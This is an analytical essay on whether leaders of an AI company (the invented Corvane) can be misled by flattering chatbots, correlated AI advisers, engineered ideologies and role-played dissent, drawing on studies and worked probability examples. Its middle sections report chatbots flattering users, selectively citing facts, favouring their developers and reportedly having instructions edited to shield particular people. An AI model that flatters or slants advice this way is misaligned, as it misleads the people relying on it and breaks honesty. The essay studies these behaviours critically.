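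The bomb may still have protected people, since the critics spared those working on it. Physicists had no such protection in the 1930s, when Stalin's police persecuted 11 employees of a leading physics institute in Kharkov, according to *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)* (2015). The bomb did not earn physicists the Party's respect, however. In January 1956, a few months after the letter against Lysenko, a Central Committee memo called some of the letter's most eminent signatories incompetent, according to *Cosmology* (2026).

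### Why need protected physics and not farming

The Soviet government needed food at least as urgently as it needed a bomb, so urgent need alone can't protect technical judgment. Comparing four fields helps show what else mattered.

| Field | What the state needed from it | Rival to the mainstream experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | More food, quickly | Lysenko, who promised it sooner | Suppressed in 1948 |
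| Nuclear physics | An atomic bomb | Nobody with another way to build one | Conference cancelled |
| Cosmology | Nothing urgent | Party ideologues | Expanding universe condemned in 1948, but no purge |
| Linguistics | Nothing urgent | Marr's followers | Stalin backed the mainstream in 1950 |

Cosmology is a useful comparison with genetics because it had no military value. *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025) says that cosmologists lacked the protection that nuclear weapons work gave physicists, and a conference in Leningrad in December 1948 condemned the theory of the expanding universe. But *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) finds no purges and no equivalent of Lysenko in postwar astronomy. A field could therefore survive without being useful to the state. Genetics suffered more partly because food mattered so much that Lysenko, who promised it, could ask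 for almost anything.

Nobody offered Stalin a way to build a bomb without modern physics, and the American bombs of 1945 had already shown that the physics worked. A bomb test also had a clear result, while a harvest depended on the weather and was reported by officials who had reason to fear giving bad news.

Suppose vernalization cuts yields by 5%, while weather typically moves them 20% up or down each year. A farm that adopts it will still see a better harvest than the year before about 43% of the time. If 100 farms each compared treated and untreated plots in the same season, and the gap between plots typically varied by 15 points from farm to farm, the average would wrongly favour vernalization less than one time in 1,000. With such trials, the specialists who asked for tests in 1929 could have settled the question within a few seasons.

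Corvane's directors would find safety claims harder to check than sales. If the safety team claims that a training method makes dangerous behaviour less likely, a year without a disaster is weak evidence, because there might have been none anyway. The directors are most vulnerable to someone like Lysenko on questions like this, especially if one researcher promises a solution in six months and the others say they need five years.

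Corvane's researchers would be much safer than Vavilov, since they could resign, publish their objections and work for a rival. Soviet geneticists could work only for the state, which also ran the courts and the prisons. Their colleagues abroad could say openly that Lysenko was wrong, but Stalin treated that support as a reason to distrust them.

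## Can AI advisers entrench what a leadership group already believes?

Trofim Lysenko kept his influence partly by promising Soviet leaders what they wanted to hear. Any leader can now have an agreeable adviser at any hour, because AI chatbots are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have measured this tendency many times but disagree about how much harm it does. They have studied individuals far more than groups, so the danger to a leadership group is partly inferred.

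### How training on approval produces flattery

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the first model until the second model scores its answers highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the second model gives those answers higher scores.

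This process can exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose people pick the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55 times out of 100. The second model will score agreeable answers only slightly higher, but training the chatbot to maximize that score could lead it to agree nearly every time.

In an early study of sycophancy, published in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that chatbots changed their answers when users disagreed. Batista and Griffiths (2026) recount this finding in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and think training on ratings is only one likely cause. They suggest that a chatbot may also treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it, or favour examples that fit the conversation so far.

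In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, because the updated model flattered users heavily. The company said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

Newer models still flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

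AI sycophancy doesn't seem to be getting worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

### What flattery does to the user

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. In another experiment, people trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system, but the reply influenced them just as much.

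These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite.

A 2025 preprint by Rathje and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, describes three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused most of the change in opinion, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Asking a chatbot to drop the compliments might therefore do little to reduce its effect on opinions. But Rathje's team set up these chatbots to agree or disagree, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that in the same research, standard models had no effect on opinions.

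Batista and Griffiths did find harm from an ordinary chatbot. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was "three even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants told a chatbot their guess, got another example, and repeated this until they had made three guesses.

When participants used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in its default form, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot instead showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it and average confidence fell by 57 points. A person who thinks the rule is "up by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess, but can see from 14, 2, 40 that the guess is wrong.

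It is much less clear that these effects build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot every other day. They became no more certain of their views than people who used a neutral chatbot, but they came to rely on it for advice nearly as much as on close friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation left participants feeling they had already talked the matter through enough.

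This last effect may matter most for a leadership group, because a director who has settled a question with a chatbot may not raise it with the colleague who would have objected.

### From 60% to 98% in three conversations

Suppose the head of Corvane, the invented AI company, is 60% sure that its new model is safe to release. She consults a chatbot on three different days, and it agrees each time. She treats each agreement as three-to-one evidence, as she would if the chatbot agreed 75% of the time when she was right and 25% of the time when she was wrong. Her starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and each agreement triples them:

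1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 40.5

Odds of 40.5 to 1 mean she is now about 98% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be 60% sure.

Real chatbots fall between these extremes. Suppose this one flatters her half the time and otherwise gives an honest opinion that is right 75% of the time. It will agree with her 87.5% of the time if she is right and 62.5% of the time if she is wrong, so each agreement multiplies her odds by only 1.4. Three agreements would raise her confidence from 60% to about 80%, provided each drew on fresh evidence. But the chatbot disagrees only when it is giving an honest opinion, so one disagreement would divide her odds by three, cutting her confidence from 60% to 33%.

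Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that people who mistake a chatbot's agreement for independent evidence grow more confident without getting closer to the truth on average. If 100 executives start out 60% sure of a claim, and each asks a chatbot that supports whichever view the executive voices, about 60 will end up almost certain that the claim is true and about 40 almost certain that it is false. Their average confidence in the claim is still 60%.

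A chatbot that never states a falsehood can still entrench a user's beliefs by choosing which facts to mention. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated users who reason perfectly from the evidence but believe the chatbot is impartial. Suppose, using the probabilities from their simulation, that 60% of the true findings about Corvane's model are alarming and 40% are reassuring. Each time the chief executive says she thinks the model is safe, the chatbot looks at two findings and mentions a reassuring one if it can. At least one of the two is reassuring 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so most of what she hears is reassuring even though most of the findings are alarming.

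In the simulations, limiting the chatbot to true statements made users less likely to become almost certain of something false, as did making them aware that it might be flattering them, but neither measure eliminated the problem. The simulations therefore show that careful reasoning isn't a complete defence. They don't show how often real people go wrong, because simulated users have no colleagues or newspapers to correct them.

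### When everyone asks the same model

Agreement within a group is usually a good sign, because people who reach the right answer separately agree more often than people who make unrelated mistakes. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a majority vote works well only if members do better than chance and their errors are not closely linked.

Suppose Corvane's seven directors must decide a yes-or-no question, and each votes as a chatbot recommends. Each chatbot is right 80% of the time. If the directors used seven chatbots whose errors were unrelated, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time. If they all used the same one and got the same answer, they would be wrong 20% of the time.

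The directors would also be much too confident. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, each of its answers is four-to-one evidence. Seven independent answers would multiply the odds by 4⁷, or 16,384, and make directors who began undecided more than 99.99% sure. But the directors have received one answer seven times, so they should be only 80% sure.

Using different models helps less than it seems to if the models tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that a set of linked opinions is worth:

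independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of opinions and ρ measures how closely their errors are linked, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, seven opinions are worth 1.75 independent ones and 100 are worth 1.98. However many advisers a board adds, the total can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, a limit that *Think More or Read More* (2026) applies to groups of AI systems.

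Correlated errors also reduce the disagreement that might have warned a leader. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a simulation of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all 14 are wrong together on about five in 100 million questions, but at a correlation of 0.5 they are all wrong on about 1.5% of questions. At least two advisers take each side on 95% of questions when errors are unrelated, but on only 63% when the correlation is 0.5.

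The closest evidence about people comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that two forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two on different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. Teammates may already have been alike, so shared information might not be the cause. Nobody seems to have run the more direct experiment, in which some groups share one AI adviser and others don't.

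If an AI model makes the same error for every director, it will unite a divided board around a mistake. If it flatters them, it will advise those who favour release to go ahead and those who favour delay to wait, which could drive them further apart. On a like-minded board, however, flattery also gives every director the same answer, and they might mistake seven repetitions of their own opinion for seven independent confirmations.

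### Executives and their chatbots

Some company leaders already consult AI systems about their work. IMD's *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era* (2025) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that he uses AI every day and that "it helps me formulate ideas". Nvidia sells chips that run AI, so Huang has a reason to praise it.

The New Republic's *Let's Replace All Corporate Chiefs With AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Mark Zuckerberg was building an AI agent to find answers he would usually get through layers of staff. This could help him if managers are hiding bad news, as Soviet officials did with poor harvests. But it also means he talks less with people who might tell him he is asking the wrong question.

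Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, built a chatbot from his own speeches, memos and columns. He suggests asking such a system for evidence that would "confirm or kill" a hunch and for an idea he is missing. Both are good requests, but a system built from his own writing is poorly suited to finding ideas he is missing.

In the best test on executives, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and the other half talked to one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano et al. think the chatbot's detailed, authoritative answers reassured people, with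 no sceptical colleague there to question them.

But the experiment covered only one share price over one month. If Nvidia's shares had soared, the optimists would have looked wise. The evidence that ChatGPT made executives more confident is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them worse forecasters.

### Flattery, loyalty and doctrine

A chatbot can also favour the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. AI judges, which Finke and Casper checked for the same bias, scored how favourable each answer was. On the resulting scale, 0 means a company's models treat their maker like any other company, and 1 means they are completely favourable to their maker and completely unfavourable to the rest.

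| Developer | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No evidence of any |

These effects are too small to notice in a single conversation. They could still matter to a developer's own leaders, who probably use their company's models and would hear the company's failures described a little more gently than a rival's. At each of the four companies whose models showed this partiality, the newest model showed the least. That may be real progress, though newer models may also be better at recognising a test and behave differently during one.

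Finke and Casper offer three possible causes of the bias. A company might intend it, or might cause it by accident, for instance by training a model on its employees' writing. Or the model might develop an unplanned tendency to protect its maker. There is some evidence that people at AI companies have intervened on purpose. An xAI engineering chief said that somebody had changed the standing instructions for Grok, the company's chatbot, to exclude sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

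Deliberately tuning a model to promote a doctrine differs from accidental flattery. Flattery follows the user's opinion, while a tuned model pushes everybody the same way. Corvane's directors could test for flattery by asking the same question from opposite sides:

| Adviser | Answer to someone who favours release | Answer to someone who favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Its honest assessment | The same assessment |
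| Flattering | Release | Delay |
| Tuned to favour release | Release | Release |

If the two answers differ, the chatbot is probably flattering the directors. If they match, the directors still need another company's model or outside evidence to tell whether the chatbot is impartial or has been tuned to favour one view. If every board member favours release, the board will see the last column only if someone pretends to disagree.

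A developer's leaders could tune a model to share their beliefs without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose Corvane's directors write the document that sets out their model's values, and include their belief that careful companies must reach superintelligence first. When they later ask the model whether to speed up, it may repeat that belief, and they may mistake its answer for independent advice. Jan Kulveit worries that AI systems will spread successionist ideas, in which case a model could also promote a doctrine that nobody chose.

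### When AI advice makes people less extreme

In the largest experiment on everyday decisions, an ordinary chatbot made people more moderate. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a random selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided without one.

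The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much choices typically vary). On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so people's increased confidence was partly justified.

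The chatbot moderated people's views, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would push people further apart. Instructing the chatbot to flatter more removed most of the moderating effect, but people who used that version were still no more extreme than those with no chatbot.

The studies conflict partly because they compared sycophantic chatbots with different things.

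| Study | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that criticised the user | More self-righteous, less willing to apologise |
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | More confident, less likely to find the rule |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | No more certain after three weeks, but more reliant on it |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Less extreme, more accurate, more confident |

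A sycophantic chatbot can therefore be worse than an impartial adviser and still better than none. AI systems can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

Conlon and Schwardmann think their chatbot helped because its useful information outweighed its flattery. That balance is likely when someone has thought about an investment for only two minutes. But Corvane's directors have argued about superintelligence for years and have heard most of what a chatbot could tell them, so more of what they got from it would be agreement. They might learn much more by asking about subjects they know less well, such as Chinese politics or employment law, or by telling the chatbot to argue against them.

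## Are small leadership groups more exposed to engineered ideologies than the public?

A flattering chatbot strengthens a leader's existing beliefs, whereas people who engineer an ideology usually want to change their audience's beliefs. A few leaders might be easier or harder to win over than a whole country.

The answer depends on what "exposed" means. Each leader might be easier to persuade than an ordinary citizen. The group might be easier to sway because fewer people have to change their minds. Or more people might try to influence it because the rewards are greater. A group can be exposed in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a board of stubborn sceptics could still be the most rewarding group in the country to influence.

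### Are leaders easier to persuade?

The closest evidence comes from politicians. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision tasks as ordinary citizens. One was a version of a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives, in which people choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Some participants read the options described as lives saved, and others read the same options described as deaths.

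According to the paper's *Supporting Materials*, 41% of politicians gambled when they read about lives saved and 80% when they read about deaths. For citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. The wording therefore moved politicians by 39 points and citizens by 35, a small difference with only about 155 politicians in the sample. Describing a delay in AI development as "losing the race" uses the same technique, and leaders seem to have no special resistance to it.

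Another task concerned a government loan programme that had recovered either $300 million or $450 million of the $500 million it had lent. Officials wanted to extend it with another $100 million. Of 382 politicians, 84% agreed, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to stick with a failing investment. But the officials predicted that the extension would recover the whole loss, so extending the programme made sense to anyone who believed them. Politicians were no more likely to agree when the loss was larger. They may simply trust officials' forecasts more than citizens do, which would help a persuader who could influence those forecasts.

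Having to defend a judgment may make politicians less careful, though it is generally expected to make people more careful. In Denmark, 889 city councillors and 2,109 other adults compared satisfaction figures for a public and a private provider of elderly care. As in Dan Kahan's gun-ban experiment, people who didn't work out the percentages could easily pick the wrong provider. The table shows how often people chose correctly when the right answer fully suited or fully contradicted their views on privatisation.

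| Group | Answer suited them | Answer contradicted them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors who had to justify their answer | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public who had to justify their answer | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

The public's improvement could be due to chance, but the councillors' decline is harder to dismiss. It came from those who had held office for at least five years, and who had probably learned to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their side. A chief executive who gives interviews every week gets similar practice at defending a position.

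Wider comparisons don't settle whether leaders and citizens respond alike. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 experimental effects measured on both political elites and ordinary people, and found that only 19 clearly differed between them. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the result but noticed that few of the experiments had affected anyone. Only 30 treatments clearly affected the elites, and 19 of those affected the public differently. However, selecting cases in which elites reacted strongly will exaggerate such gaps.

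An engineered ideology might also appeal to leaders by giving them a reason to keep power. In five experiments, Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas found local politicians, state legislators and members of the public similarly willing to entrench their own party. The most willing included committed ideologues and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. These results suggest that leaders, who already have power, are about as tempted by it as anyone else would be.

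### Education and extremism

Education hasn't reliably kept people out of violent movements. In 2003 the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková found that 47% of 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, had attended secondary school, compared with 38% of the Lebanese population. The fighters' biographies came from Hezbollah's own newspaper, whose writers had reason to flatter them.

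Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) that nearly half of the violent Islamists whose university subject they could identify had studied engineering, while engineers were rare in violent left-wing groups. This suggests that certain doctrines appeal to certain kinds of people, and someone designing an ideology for a particular audience would look for such a match. It doesn't show that engineers are gullible, and hardly any of them ever join a violent group.

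Militant groups also choose their members, as the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out. Suppose 200 graduates and 800 other people volunteer, and the group accepts half of the graduates but only one in eight of the others. Graduates would then make up half of the members but only a fifth of the volunteers. A well-educated membership can therefore reflect the group's preference for educated recruits more than educated people's support for its ideology.

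### Knowledge and AI persuasion

Recent experiments on AI persuasion come closer to an engineered campaign. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policies. AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters or professional canvassers did. On a 100-point scale, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. Knowledge helped a little, though these figures measure AI's lead over humans rather than its total effect.

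AI leaders know far more than most people about AI but not necessarily about politics or history, so a persuader might have more success with a doctrine about those subjects than with one about AI. It is also unclear whether being good with numbers would help leaders resist, since researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the finding that it makes bias worse.

Studies of opinion change are an unreliable guide to how a director would vote in a boardroom. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked with a persuasive AI system were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most.

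One likely advantage of AI company leaders is that they know an AI system can be told to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies in which a short warning about this gave people some protection. In an American experiment with 2,144 people, the strongest of several warnings about bias cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. But AI tends to be less persuasive to people who distrust it, and executives may trust a model their own company built.

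Jan Kulveit predicts that people closer to building AGI feel more pressure to adopt comforting ideas about it. If he is right, leaders would be easier to persuade on that subject, but nobody has tested this. Together, these studies give little reason to think that leaders are much easier or harder to persuade than other people.

### Seven votes

Suppose somebody has designed a doctrine for Corvane's seven directors, and each director has a 20% chance of adopting it. The doctrine prevails if at least four do. If the directors make up their minds independently, the chance of that is

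35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³ + 21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 3.3%

The terms cover exactly four, five, six and seven converts. The 35, for example, is the number of ways to choose four of the seven directors.

If the directors always move together, they behave like one person, and the chance is 20%. This could happen because they defer to one another, or because they all consult an AI model that makes the same error for everyone. If they move together half the time and independently otherwise, the chance is

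0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 3.3% ≈ 11.7%

A board whose members move together can be more exposed to a doctrine than one whose members are easier to persuade but decide independently. If each director has a 5% chance of adopting the doctrine and they always move together, it prevails 5% of the time. Among independent directors who each have a 20% chance of adopting it, it prevails only 3.3% of the time. Someone assessing a board should therefore worry more about whether its members think independently than about how clever they are.

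| Chance that each person adopts the doctrine | Seven people, independent | Seven, together half the time | Seven, always together | Millions of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 2.5% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 20% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 71% | 66% | 60% | Almost 100% |

The last row shows that once each person is more likely than not to adopt the doctrine, a large public is almost certain to produce a majority for it, while a small group may avoid one by chance. Small groups are therefore more exposed than the public only to doctrines that most people would reject.

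Most engineered ideologies are probably in the range where small groups are at a disadvantage, because lasting conversion is hard. In experiments by Hackenburg and Wagner's team, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system. But the average effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points within five to ten months. These were also ordinary policies, and accepting a doctrine requires a much bigger change.

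Members of the public don't form their views independently either. If each person in a country had a 20% chance of adopting the doctrine, but half the time everyone made the same choice, perhaps because they all watched the same television channel, the doctrine would win a majority about 10% of the time, close to the 11.7% for the seven directors. A large population is safer only to the extent that its members hear different things.

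Exposure rises quickly as a group shrinks. If Anthropic had three founders left instead of seven, and each independently had a 20% chance of adopting an ideology, the chance that a majority would adopt it would rise from 3.3% to 10.4%. At xAI, persuading Elon Musk alone might be enough.

The model leaves out how directors influence each other after the first conversion. There is a 79% chance (1 − 0.8⁷) that at least one of Corvane's seven directors adopts the doctrine, and that director can then argue for it as a trusted colleague. A respected sceptic could also talk the convert out of it. Even if a majority adopted the doctrine, this wouldn't be ideological capture as long as the directors would still change their minds when the evidence changed.

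### A dozen people or ten million

Someone with 1,000 hours for persuasion could spend 83 hours on each of a dozen leaders, or about a third of a second on each of ten million voters. AI narrows this difference because it can talk to many people at once. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments, with 19,145 participants, in which leading models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

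Reaching a whole electorate is still expensive. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that put the cost of persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Traditional methods are easier to expand for now. At $50 each, persuading ten million voters would cost $500 million.

Now suppose that a decision by Corvane's board is worth $1 billion to a supplier or a foreign government. Raising the chance of a favourable vote by one percentage point would be worth $10 million, or about $1.4 million per director. With that money, the supplier could fund the institute whose papers a director reads and hire a former colleague he admires to run it.

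But putting more effort into each person may not persuade them much better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that giving AI systems information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 points to their effect on opinions, and no method of personalising added more than one point. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports similar results from another team, whose customised messages and long chats worked no better than one basic argument.

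These experiments tested a weak form of personalized persuasion. Hackenburg and Tappin's team gave the models details such as a person's age, party and reasons for an opinion, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Someone trying to persuade a founder could study ten years of his interviews and then spend several evenings with him. That might work much better, or the founder might notice the effort and grow suspicious.

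Anybody can reach the public by buying advertisements, but a chief executive's staff turn strangers away. The people best placed to introduce an ideology to a leader are therefore those the leader already talks to, such as investors, old friends or, in Donald Trump's case, David Sacks. A campaign aimed at millions also attracts journalists and opponents who can answer it, but few outsiders hear what friends tell a leader in private.

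A persuader can reach both the public and powerful people with the same doctrine. Effective accelerationism, for example, spread on social media and also reached Marc Andreessen.

### Staff, rivals and evidence

Leaders have staff who can check claims for them, which the participants in these experiments lacked. The AI systems that Hackenburg and Wagner's team tested made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Hardly anyone could check that many claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, but a chief executive could send them to an analyst and have an answer the next day.

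Rivals also challenge one another's ideas, as they did over handover in November 2026, and a company that acts on a false belief about its customers will lose money. These checks are much weaker against beliefs that the whole industry shares or that nobody can test for 20 years.

Leaders don't always use the evidence they have. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. Opinion polls are easy to find, and elites have staff who could look them up. They probably didn't check because they thought they already knew.

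Publics have adopted destructive ideologies as well. The Nazi Party won 37% of the vote in July 1932, more than any other German party. Its millions of voters made it too large to ignore, but it never won a majority in a free election. It gained power when a few men around President Paul von Hindenburg persuaded him to appoint Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933. University students were susceptible too, and Nazi students took over the national student union in 1931.

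A list of such cases can't show which kind of group is more exposed, because people remember the ideologies that won but rarely record the ones that a cabinet heard about and ignored.

### Comparisons nobody has made

Nobody seems to have presented the same engineered doctrine to leaders and ordinary citizens and compared how many in each group adopted it. The experiments on politicians tested their choices and their reading of evidence, while the AI persuasion experiments used members of the public. Neither included the heads of AI companies. The closest is an experiment in which ChatGPT made executives more confident about Nvidia's share price, though it didn't test whether they would adopt a doctrine.

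No one seems to have compared the persuasive effect of months of personal attention with that of a short conversation. Researchers couldn't ethically spend months trying to convert a chief executive to a harmful belief, so the evidence will probably have to come from lobbying records and memoirs.

Researchers could more easily measure how often the members of a real board move together. They could recruit 200 seven-member boards of charities and small companies and have an AI system argue separately to each member for something harmless, such as choosing committee chairs by lottery. The members would then discuss it and vote in private. With a fifth of all members in favour, the lottery should have a majority on about seven boards if members decide independently, and on about 23 if they move together half the time.

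## Do devil's advocates, red teams and dissent channels work?

A doubt can help a board only if somebody voices it and the others are willing to act on it. Psychologists have tested ways of getting people to voice doubts, mostly in the laboratory, and governments have tried them on real decisions since the 1970s. These methods have worked much better at getting people to voice doubts than at getting others to act on them.

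### Janis's remedies

Irving Janis wanted leaders to keep their own preference to themselves at first and to ask every member to criticise the plan. He also recommended having two separate groups work on the same question, inviting outside experts, having one member play devil's advocate at each meeting, and holding a last meeting to raise remaining doubts. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings and asked two of them, his brother Robert and Theodore Sorensen, to challenge weak arguments.

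In 1961, some officials already had doubts about invading Cuba. Janis notes that three officials outside the group strongly objected, and that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, didn't pass their objections on. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their votes but skipped Arthur Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. Inviting the three officials or holding a second meeting might have been enough to bring out the objections.

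A group can also let a doubter speak and ignore him, which is easier when everyone expects his objection. James Thomson, a historian who had worked in the White House, described how Lyndon Johnson's circle "domesticated" its critics during the Vietnam War. A critic was welcome as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and didn't question the policy's basic assumptions. When Bill Moyers, one of these critics, arrived at a meeting, Johnson greeted him with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

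### Assigned dissent and real dissent

In devil's advocacy, part of a group criticises a plan without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, it builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan reported in 1986 that both methods led to better recommendations than ordinary discussion aimed at agreement, and that dialectical inquiry was the best at exposing a plan's assumptions. But people in the ordinary discussions were happier with the decision and more eager to work together again, so a real board might well drop the two formal methods.

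Charles Schwenk combined the experiments in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy worked better than an expert's recommendation alone, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out that such techniques might help by making a group work methodically, rather than through disagreement.

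The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if critics believe what they argue. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant judged a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other participants. Two of these others agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. For some participants, a third person argued for a high payment. The researchers kept this person's arguments identical but presented them as a true opinion in some cases and as devil's advocacy in others.

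Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. They then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who really held the assigned position, one who really opposed it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. People came up with more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates.

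Role-played dissent may harden a majority partly because the majority rehearses its own case without having to win anyone over. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that one can't argue with somebody who is pretending.

A group also has a sensible reason to discount an assigned critic. Suppose Corvane's directors are 80% sure that a model is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. One director objects sincerely, and the others know she would object 60% of the time if the model were unsafe and 15% of the time if it were safe. Because she is four times as likely to object to an unsafe model, her objection should cut the odds to 1 to 1, leaving them only 50% sure. If the chair had told her to object, she would have done so whether or not the model was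 safe, so the fact that she objected would be no evidence. Her arguments might still be good, but the directors would have to judge them on their merits.

The exercise can even make the directors more confident. If they answer the assigned objections and treat that as a passed test that doubles the odds in the plan's favor, their confidence rises from 80% (4 to 1) to 89% (8 to 1). Whether that increase is justified depends on how hard the critic tried to find flaws.

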